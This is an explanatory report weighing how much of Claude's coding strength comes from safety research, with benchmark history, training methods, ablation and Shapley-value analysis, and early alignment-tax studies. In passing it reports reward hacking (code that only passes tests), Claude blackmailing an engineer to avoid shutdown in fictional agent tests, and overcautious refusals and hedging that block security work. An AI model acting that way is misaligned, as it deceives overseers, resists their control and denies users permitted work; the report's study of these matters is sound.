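# How much of Claude's coding strength can be credited to safety research

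## Claude's record in coding and the causes proposed for it

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in 2021, and it has presented itself from the start as concerned with safety. Much of its published work is safety research, which aims to make AI systems honest, controllable and harmless. Since mid-2024, Claude models have also been among the strongest at programming, both in writing code on request and in working as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with tools such as a file editor and a command line.

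Some people think Claude's coding strength comes partly from safety research. Others credit the amount of training on programming tasks, the data, the tools Anthropic built for programmers, or its early decision to sell to businesses. The dispute is hard to settle partly because safety research has no clear definition. For example, training a model to do what its user meant is both alignment work (the effort to give a system the aims its makers intend) and product improvement.

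### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2

Accounts of Claude's coding record usually start with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In Anthropic's in-house test of fixing bugs and adding functions to existing code, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for the older Claude 3 Opus. The comparison included no models from other companies.

Anthropic upgraded the model in October 2024. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgraded version scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of every other public model. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, all of which human reviewers had judged solvable.

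OpenAI then led for much of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports lengths of about 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude's figure was double that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the margin is uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few were left to establish an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

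Claude compares less well with rival models on general ability than on coding. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers mathematics, science and other subjects as well as code. The table compares selected Claude releases with the best rival model available by the end of the same month.

| Month | Claude model | ECI | Best rival | ECI |
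|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 |
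| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 |

Most of these scores have an error of two or three points either way, so several of the gaps mean little. There is a clearer pattern in Epoch AI's count of successive record-holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Of the thirteen from September 2024 to June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and only the last, Fable 5, from Anthropic. Whatever Anthropic was doing well in those two years showed up far more in software work than in overall performance.

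In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's papers for its stock-market listing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a "rough patch" in the third quarter of 2026 in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to others. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on the general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

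Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. It is the largest and most expensive model Anthropic sells to the general public, and costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Carl Franzen, 2026) gives the launch figures for two coding benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, where a solution counts only if it is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, the same three models scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%, respectively.

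Anthropic chose these comparisons, and the test conditions were not quite equal. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a very high effort setting (effort is how much computation the model spends on a task) and Carbon at a medium one. Outside evidence still supports the same conclusion. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of eleven high-value fields but called it bad at software engineering.

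### The Remote Labor Index

Coding benchmarks mostly use short, self-contained problems. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), a team from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to test how far agents could get with whole paid jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. The fields include architecture, video animation and product design as well as software, so the index is better evidence about agent work in general than about programming.

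The main figure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects where human reviewers judged the agent's deliverable "at least as good as the professional's."

In October 2025, the highest-scoring agent, a product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or six of them. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% (five projects) and GPT-5 at 1.7% (four). These differences are too small to rank the agents.

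Scores then rose quickly. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%, and that a new round of tests in mid-2026 put GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. The test setup had also changed. In the new round, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but its rate would still have been the highest, at 14.6%, if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

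Claude Fable 5.2 also scores higher than the cheaper Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this gain as large and important. He notes that Fable barely improves on Opus 5.5 on some other tests and does slightly worse on a couple, and he does not expect users to find it appreciably better for most purposes.

This record does not mean that Claude can replace a programmer or an office's staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

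### How a company makes such a model, and what happens to it afterwards

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including a lot of computer code. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. By the end of this stage, the model has learned a lot about programming languages but does not reliably do what it is asked. It may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

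Post-training is everything the company does to the model after that. One part is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The second model then scores the first model's answers, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

Another part is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a task, a program grades the attempt, and training again shifts the model towards high-scoring attempts. The task, its tools and its grader together make up an RL environment. In programming, the grader is often a set of tests that the new code must pass, which take little computing power to run, even millions of times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review,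 credits RL with the gains in coding and mathematics because a machine can check the answers. The weakness of automatic grading is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the job, for instance by writing code that does nothing beyond passing the tests.

Alignment training, which aims at honest and harmless conduct, is part of post-training and often uses the same methods as the rest of it. A company that improves its post-training may well change conduct and coding ability together, and an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell which part of the training caused which change.

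The October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates how much a model can improve after pretraining. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives the upgraded model the same knowledge cutoff as the original, April 2024, yet its score on Epoch's index rose from 130.0 to 134.3. This is consistent with Anthropic keeping the pretrained model and redoing the later training, though a shared cutoff date does not prove it.

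A finished model only produces text, so to work on a program it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, files, memory and instructions. In an engineering post that byteflare-co has translated into Japanese, Anthropic explains that the harness writes the prompt, reads the model's output, carries out the action and puts the result into the next prompt. Anthropic adds that the same model's scores on SWE-bench can differ greatly between harnesses. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness for programmers.

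The last proposed cause is the company's customers. Their payments fund computing power for the next model, and the company learns from their complaints where the current one fails. If most customers are programmers, most of those complaints will be about programming.

### Five proposed causes

The explanations on offer attach to different points in that process:

- Safety research: methods that Anthropic developed to make Claude honest and controllable also made it better at following instructions, staying on a long task and solving problems without cheating.
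- Scale of reinforcement learning: Anthropic put more computing power, or more and better RL environments, into training on programming tasks than its rivals did.
- Coding data: Claude learned from more code, or better code, than other models.
- Tools such as Claude Code: a good harness gets more out of the same model, and building the two side by side lets each improve the other.
- Enterprise focus: Anthropic chose early to sell to businesses, many of which wanted software, so it had the motive and the money to make coding its priority.

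These explanations can all be true, and some of the causes may lead to others. For example, a company that sells to programmers has a reason to build more programming environments for training, so the enterprise focus may have contributed to the reinforcement learning. Advocates of safety research can similarly argue that work against reward hacking made the reinforcement learning more productive.

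### Why the answer matters

People who fear advanced AI often work on safety at the companies that build it because they assume their work lowers the danger. If safety research also makes models markedly more capable, some of that work speeds up the development they worry about, and its benefit has to be weighed against the lost time. But competitors will also want to copy a safety method that improves the product, even if no law requires it. If safety research contributed little to Claude's coding, there is less reason to worry about acceleration, but other companies also have less commercial reason to follow Anthropic's example.

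Coding ability matters more because AI companies use it to build their next models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing papers as making this the core of its business plan. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far the process had already gone, and Newsroom America reports that the pace of progress at the company may have doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It would presumably withhold a full account of why Claude codes well for the same reason.

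## Stating the question so that it can be answered

Even if Anthropic published everything about how it trains Claude, two careful readers could draw opposite conclusions about how much safety research contributed to its coding strength. They might disagree about which work counts as safety research, what to compare Claude with, or what "coding strength" means. These choices can move the answer from almost nothing to a large share, so they need to come before the evidence.

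### Which work counts as safety research

Preference training, or RLHF, is a good test for any definition of safety research because it began as a safety technique and companies now rely on it to make their chatbots useful.

One option is to define safety research by its motive. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to the field "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI, and they list preference training among the research that qualifies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions a long-running debate over whether preference training "really" was safety research, and sides with those who think it was. The problem with this definition is that the same technique can count as safety research or not, depending on who uses it and why. A researcher who develops preference training so that humans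 can keep control of future systems is doing safety research, but a product manager who orders more of it because customers like the answers is not, even if the code is identical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that many people in the field reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under that narrower definition, training a chatbot not to insult people wouldn't count either.

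Another option is to classify research by method. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) did this for 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, at 39%, was work on human feedback, which includes preference training. Under this rule, preference training is always safety research, so even a company with no interest in safety would count as doing a lot of it. Some newer methods can't be classified this way. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a stage between pretraining and post-training that teaches a model safety and general reasoning from the same text, so the safety part can't be separated from the rest.

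Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Safetywashing*. A research goal belongs to safety only if progress on it is measurably separate from progress in general ability. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability benchmarks to one number per model, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that number. Two benchmarks of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with it at 78.7% and 62.1%. Ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so preference training fails the test.

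That result is about benchmarks, though. It means people prefer the answers of more capable models, but it doesn't show how much preference training itself adds to ability. The rule also answers much of the coding question in advance, because a technique that clearly improved coding would no longer count as safety research.

Sorting by team would classify the same work differently depending on who did it. On its website, Anthropic lists Alignment, Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts as separate research teams, alongside Engineering and a few others. Preference training would count as safety research if the Alignment team did it, but as product work if Engineering did. The team names are not much of a guide either, since Anthropic describes Engineering as building the systems that make Claude "reliable and trustworthy", which could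 equally describe safety work.

In 2023, Anthropic divided its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities research developed new methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, including preference training, while alignment science tested whether such methods work. If safety research has improved Claude's coding, most of the improvement probably came from alignment capabilities, since alignment science mainly produces measurements.

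The last option is to count only what a developer indifferent to safety would not have done anyway. Delaney and colleagues examined companies' incentives for each kind of safety research and concluded that the largest benefit of preference training is that it makes models much more helpful. A purely commercial developer would therefore have adopted it sooner or later, so this option treats it as ordinary product work. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, used a similar argument to defend it against the charge of speeding up AI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him as calling it "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it." Conjecture considers this kind of argument dangerous and replies that markets only approach efficiency under heavy competition, which means that a profitable technique can go unused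 for years. If so, safety researchers deserve credit for how much sooner preference training arrived because of them, although by 2026 that head start presumably matters little.

This rule also biases the answer towards zero. Delaney and colleagues name three areas that companies have little incentive to pursue: small demonstrations of deceptive AI for researchers to study, the risks of many AI systems interacting, and systems with safety built in from the start, for example through formal proofs. All three would still count as safety research, but none would obviously help with coding.

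No fact about Claude determines which of these rules is right. It is more practical to ask about a named technique than a category, for example "How much worse would Claude code without preference training?" The answer doesn't depend on whether preference training counts as safety research, and readers can decide that for themselves.

### What to compare Claude with

Crediting something with a result means comparing the real world with one where that thing is missing. The simplest comparison is between Claude and the same model built without one technique. This experiment, called an ablation, keeps everything else the same and measures how much performance drops.

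We still have to decide what would have replaced preference training. No company would sell a model straight after pretraining. Without preference training, it would train the model on examples of good answers instead, which Christiano thought worked "nearly as well". Preference training looks far more valuable when compared with no further training than when compared with this likely replacement.

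Removing Anthropic's safety staff is a much larger change. The company could have spent their salaries and computing power on something else, perhaps on coding, so safety research as a whole could have held Claude's coding back even if each of its techniques helped a little. But Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract talent and customers, and Anthropic would have lost that too. Anthropic might not even exist, since it gives the need for safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason for its existence.

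A third comparison is with a world in which nobody published the technique. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early version of preference training in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, and some of them later helped to found it. Without that paper, Claude might have improved more slowly, but so might ChatGPT and Gemini. The answer also depends on whether "safety research" means Anthropic's or the whole field's.

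### Level and lead

Coding strength can mean a benchmark score, success in real use or a lead over rivals. Benchmark scores are the easiest to obtain, but a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful model. For instance, training a model to stop reward hacking could lower its score while making it more useful to programmers.

The choice between asking about Claude's level and asking about its lead matters even more. The level question is why Claude codes as well as it does, and the lead question is why it codes better than its rivals. On FrontierCode 2.0, for example, the level question is why Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, and the lead question is why it scores 6.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

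A method that every laboratory uses can explain why Claude is good at programming, but not why it might be better than GPT. One such method is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Today's leading models all build on it and would be far worse at programming without it. Preference training in its published form is another. But if two companies use the same method with different skill, that difference may explain part of a lead.

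In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, but that it had regularly released safety research. A company that does this shares its safety methods with rivals and keeps its other methods private, so one would expect its lead to come mostly from work outside safety. This is only a rough expectation, because companies also have a commercial reason to hold back safety research when it makes models more capable, as Delaney and colleagues point out.

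### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic trained four versions of a model, one with safety work, one with reinforcement learning on coding tasks ("coding RL"), one with both, and one with neither, and gave them all the same programming problems. The numbers here are invented.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Safety work only | 26% |
| Coding RL only | 50% |
| Both | 64% |

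Together, the two causes add 44 points (64 − 20). Removing safety work from the finished model lowers its score by 14 points (64 − 50), but adding it to a model that has neither raises the score by only 6 (26 − 20). Both figures are correct, so an advocate of safety research can quote 14 and a sceptic can quote 6.

Removing coding RL lowers the score by 38 points (64 − 26), and adding it first raises the score by 30 (50 − 20). The total gain is 44 points, but the two removal figures add up to 52, which is 8 too many, and the two figures for adding first add up to 36, which is 8 too few.

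The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1951, divides the credit so that it does add up. The idea is to add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and to average what each cause contributes when its turn comes. For n causes, the share of cause i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here, T is a set of causes that does not include i, |T| is the number of causes in it, and v(T) is the solve rate when only those causes are present. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. The part with the factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in T come before i. With two causes there are only two orders, so each fraction is ½:

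- Safety work: ½ × (26 − 20) + ½ × (64 − 50) = 10 points
- Coding RL: ½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (64 − 26) = 34 points

The shares add up to 44. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), which applies the method to charities, explains that only this division meets four simple requirements: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the order of arrival doesn't matter, and a contributor who never changes anything gets nothing. This makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a contributor were removed. If Anthropic dropped its safety work, the model would lose 14 points, even though safety's share of the credit is 10.

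The shares also depend on how one groups the causes. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends out vaccination reminders in an Indian state. Its share is 250,000 vaccinations if he counts the government as one body, but only about 45,000 if he counts it as ten agencies that are all necessary. Similarly, suppose coding RL needs both training tasks and computing power to have any effect. Counting them as two causes instead of one cuts the share of safety work from 10 points to about 8.7, though all four solve rates are unchanged.

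People propose five causes for Claude's coding strength. A full calculation of how much each contributes would need 32 versions of the model, one for every combination of causes. Nobody outside Anthropic could train any of them.

A hypothetical rival solves 60% of the problems. It has the same coding RL as Claude and uses Anthropic's published safety methods, which raise its score from 50% to 60%. Claude leads by 4 points. Coding RL and the published safety methods cannot explain any of that lead, because both companies use them. If the companies are alike in everything else, the lead comes from the unpublished part of Anthropic's safety research.

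In this example, safety work accounts for 14 points of Claude's level when measured by removal, or 10 by the Shapley value, but only 4 points of its lead. If Anthropic had published none of its methods, the rival would have stayed at 50% and Claude would have led by 14 points.

Real companies differ in many ways at once, and the work a rival lacks may not be safety research. A 4-point lead could come from a 10-point advantage in data and a 6-point disadvantage in something else. Luck could also account for much of the lead, because with 500 problems the standard error on the gap between two scores is about 3 points if the results are independent.

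### Why the contributions do not add up

The figures in the example don't add up because the causes interact, meaning the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. Safety work adds 6 points on its own and 14 on top of coding RL. The extra 8 points can't be credited to either cause alone, so the Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the unit. Safety work multiplies the solve rate by 1.30 without coding RL and by 1.28 with it, so someone comparing the same four numbers as ratios would find almost no interaction.

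Overdetermination, a different problem, arises when either of two causes would have been enough. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Without either man, the other would still have invented it. Judged by removal, neither deserves any credit, whereas the Shapley value gives them half each. Preference training and training on good answers may be a similar pair. If each can produce most of the other's effect, removing one will do little damage, and a careless reader could conclude that neither matters.

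In mediation, one cause works through another. Suppose safety researchers repair a faulty grader, and the model then learns more from its coding tasks. The safety work has improved Claude through reinforcement learning, but an ablation that removes the safety training and keeps the repaired grader would miss this benefit. Demand from business customers also works this way if it led to more training tasks. Giving both the customers and the training tasks full credit for the same improvement would count it twice.

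It is easy to double count in this way. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic uses its chips at 60% of their capacity and then buys more. Problems with the new connections between chips lower the rate to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. One could credit the engineers with making training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would then be counting the same gain twice.

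### What small models can and cannot tell us

Full-size experiments are so expensive that researchers usually run ablations on much smaller models, and the results may not hold for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the measured value of an improvement can depend heavily on the scale of training.

One study measured improvements to pretraining by how much computing power each saves in reaching a given pretraining loss. The most important was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the study estimated the gain at about 350 times. Testing only the smallest models would have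 badly underestimated it.

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fitted statistical models to existing results and concluded that improvements which grow with scale had not contributed much. Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing designs themselves, which is better evidence that the gap widens. Their extrapolation is much shakier, because their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Their central estimate for all improvements together was a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, but a 25% change in the assumed difference between how fast the two designs improve moved it anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000.

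Most of the smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested had about the same effect at every size they tried. A small ablation can therefore give the right answer, but an experiment at a single size can't show whether it has.

The study also found that the improvements interact strongly. Experiments that changed one component at a time predicted that four later refinements to the Transformer would together make training 3.55 times as efficient, but the actual figure was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. The study compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T did because the parts do not fit together, which makes the modern engine look more important than it was. The removal figures in the worked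 example are exaggerated in the same way, since they add up to 52 points when the total is only 44.

Even the rate of progress depended on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved version of the Transformer. The series became about 63% more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stayed at a factor of two, so it made no progress by that measure. Similarly, a laboratory can improve greatly on its own old models without gaining on its current rivals.

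These numbers do not apply directly to safety research. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning. They also note that some methods make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Their example is constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model judge answers against written principles. But there is no reason to assume that post-training is free of the same problem. If removing a safety method lowers a small open model's coding score by two points, removing it from Claude could lower the score by more or less, or even raise it.

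Researchers can reduce this doubt by repeating an ablation at several model sizes to see whether the effect grows. They should also test the safety method together with strong coding RL, which few groups outside the large companies can afford. A university laboratory that tests a safety method in isolation measures something like the 6 points in the worked example, and it would need the rest of the finished model to measure the 14.

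## Training with and without safety methods

Training Claude with and without a safety method, then comparing how well the two versions program, would settle much of the argument. Nobody seems to have published such an ablation. Several published experiments are similar, but each lacks something, such as coding tasks, a large enough model or a clean comparison.

### How to run the test

Both versions should start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, so that earlier training can't explain a difference between them. If the safety method comes before reinforcement learning (RL), both versions should then go through the same coding RL. Otherwise the test would miss any effect that appears only once the model starts practising on programming tasks.

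Researchers also have to decide how to use the computing power saved by training a version without the safety method. They could train that version on the same amount of neutral text, which tests whether the content of the safety training matters, or give it more programming practice, which tests whether the company would have done better to use the computing power on coding directly. A safety method could easily improve coding more than neutral text does but less than extra programming practice does. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning the two versions, since it is tempting to take more care over the one they hope will do better.

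Both versions then attempt the same tasks, which neither saw in training, with the same harness and budget. In an invented example, the version with the safety method solves 310 of 500 tasks (62%) and the other solves 295 (59%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error on the 3-point gap is about 3.1 points, so the gap could easily be luck.

But the scores are related, because many tasks are easy for both versions or too hard for both. Only the tasks on which the versions differ tell us anything. Say the first version alone solves b = 40 tasks and the second alone solves c = 25, out of n = 500. The standard error is then:

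√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(65 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.6 points

That halves the uncertainty without extra work. Even so, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so 500 tasks are barely enough to detect a gain of this size.

This error bar accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not in training. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models because of random factors such as the order of the data. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points from run to run, a comparison of one run of each version has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Four runs of each reduce it to about 1.9. Training that many models of Claude's size would be extremely expensive, so most researchers either use small models or skip the repeats.

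### How safety training might help or hurt a coding agent

Besides preference training, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior with constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a variant called character training. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait such as open-mindedness, produces several responses to each, and ranks the responses by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then trains a preference model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude.

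Anthropic first used character training in Claude 3 and expects that "successful alignment interventions will increase, not decrease, the value of AI models". Its evidence, which has little to do with programming, was that many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to. Anthropic thought this might be partly due to character training.

The best case for a link to coding is probably instruction-following. Programmers' requests usually include constraints, such as leaving one file alone or keeping an old function working, and code that ignores them is often useless even if it runs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used preference training to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. It was also better at answering questions about code, though code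 made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. However, they supported the finding about code with only a few hand-picked examples and did not measure how often the improvement occurred.

Asking when unsure should matter more as tasks get longer, because an agent that misreads an ambiguous request in its first few minutes can waste hours of work. If an agent truthfully reports that two tests still fail, a programmer can start there, whereas a false claim of success may go unnoticed until the software breaks. Agents on long tasks also rely on their own earlier notes, so a false note can mislead them. InstructGPT gives some reason to think that training can reduce false statements. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

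Safety training can also make a model less useful for coding, most obviously by causing refusals, especially in security work. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, point out that an agent with permission to check a system may have to find the weak function, show that an attacker could reach it, and confirm that a repair blocks the attack. Each step looks much like an attack, and a model that refuses any of them can't finish the job.

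A milder problem is excessive caution. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. An agent with the same habit might keep stopping to ask for permission. Preference training also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which could hurt results when a programmer generates several attempts and keeps the best one.

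### Alignment taxes and bonuses in 2021 and 2022

An alignment tax is ability that a model loses through alignment training, and an alignment bonus is ability that it gains. InstructGPT is the best-known early case of a tax. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples and then used the rankings for preference training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests.

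The table shows scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column is for a version whose reinforcement learning also included pretraining text, which OpenAI added so the model wouldn't lose what it had learned.

| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | Preference training | Preference training plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
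| SQuADv2 | 6 billion | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 175 billion | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 6 billion | 30.1 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The added text reversed almost all of the performance loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP. It helped less without worked examples in the prompt, where the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and the added text raised it only to 15.2. A model trained on the contractors' example answers, with no reinforcement learning, scored 15.8, so the preference step may not have caused most of that loss. Ouyang and colleagues ran no coding benchmark, so their results don't show whether the training made InstructGPT worse at programming.

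Anthropic did test programming at around the same time, but with a prompt instead of training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), the prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, placed before each problem. The models, which had already had extra training on Python code, were tested on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and QuixBugs, a set of small bug-fixing problems recast in the same form. The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but noticeably raised those of the two largest, at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The paper presents these results only as graphs, without exact scores.

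Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the comparison with actual preference training. This is probably the closest early match to the test described above. They gave Anthropic's standard preference training to models that had trained on Python code from GitHub, then compared them with the originals on HumanEval. The human feedback contained almost no code, because the crowdworkers mostly weren't programmers, so any gain had to carry over from ordinary conversation.

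Once again the small models got worse and the large ones improved. To check that the result didn't depend on sampling settings, the researchers tried ten combinations on both 52-billion-parameter versions and kept the best for each. They also varied the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 100, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Preference training helped at every number of attempts, so the loss of variety in the models' answers did not cancel the gain. Bai and colleagues suggest that the training had improved general instruction-following.

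Two of their other results make this gain much less impressive. When they gave the original model a prompt with a couple of coding examples, it slightly outscored the preference-trained model, using a tiny fraction of the resources. The training may have done little more than teach the model what sort of answer the test required. And when the prompt contained buggy code, preference training gave no advantage. Real software is full of bugs, so the second result may be more relevant to agents. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, which is few for measuring a gain that the researchers call modest.

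On general language tests, Bai and colleagues again found that alignment training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models, at least when the prompt gave no worked examples. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no". InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern. On SQuADv2, preference training alone lowered its largest model's score by 18 points and its two smaller models' scores by about 10 each. The two companies used different training methods and mostly different tests, so the size of the loss seems to depend on both. There is no good reason to assume that the loss is the same for all safety training, or that it disappears in every large model.

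The comparison has become less useful since then. In 2022 people still used models straight from pretraining, but every leading model now gets extensive post-training, and any competent post-training would provide much of the gain that comes from learning to follow instructions.

Alignment training on conversations may not carry over to agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains that most of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots. But in fictional tests where Claude worked as an agent and faced replacement, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. We therefore can't assume that any coding gains from alignment training on chats carry over to agents either.

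### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

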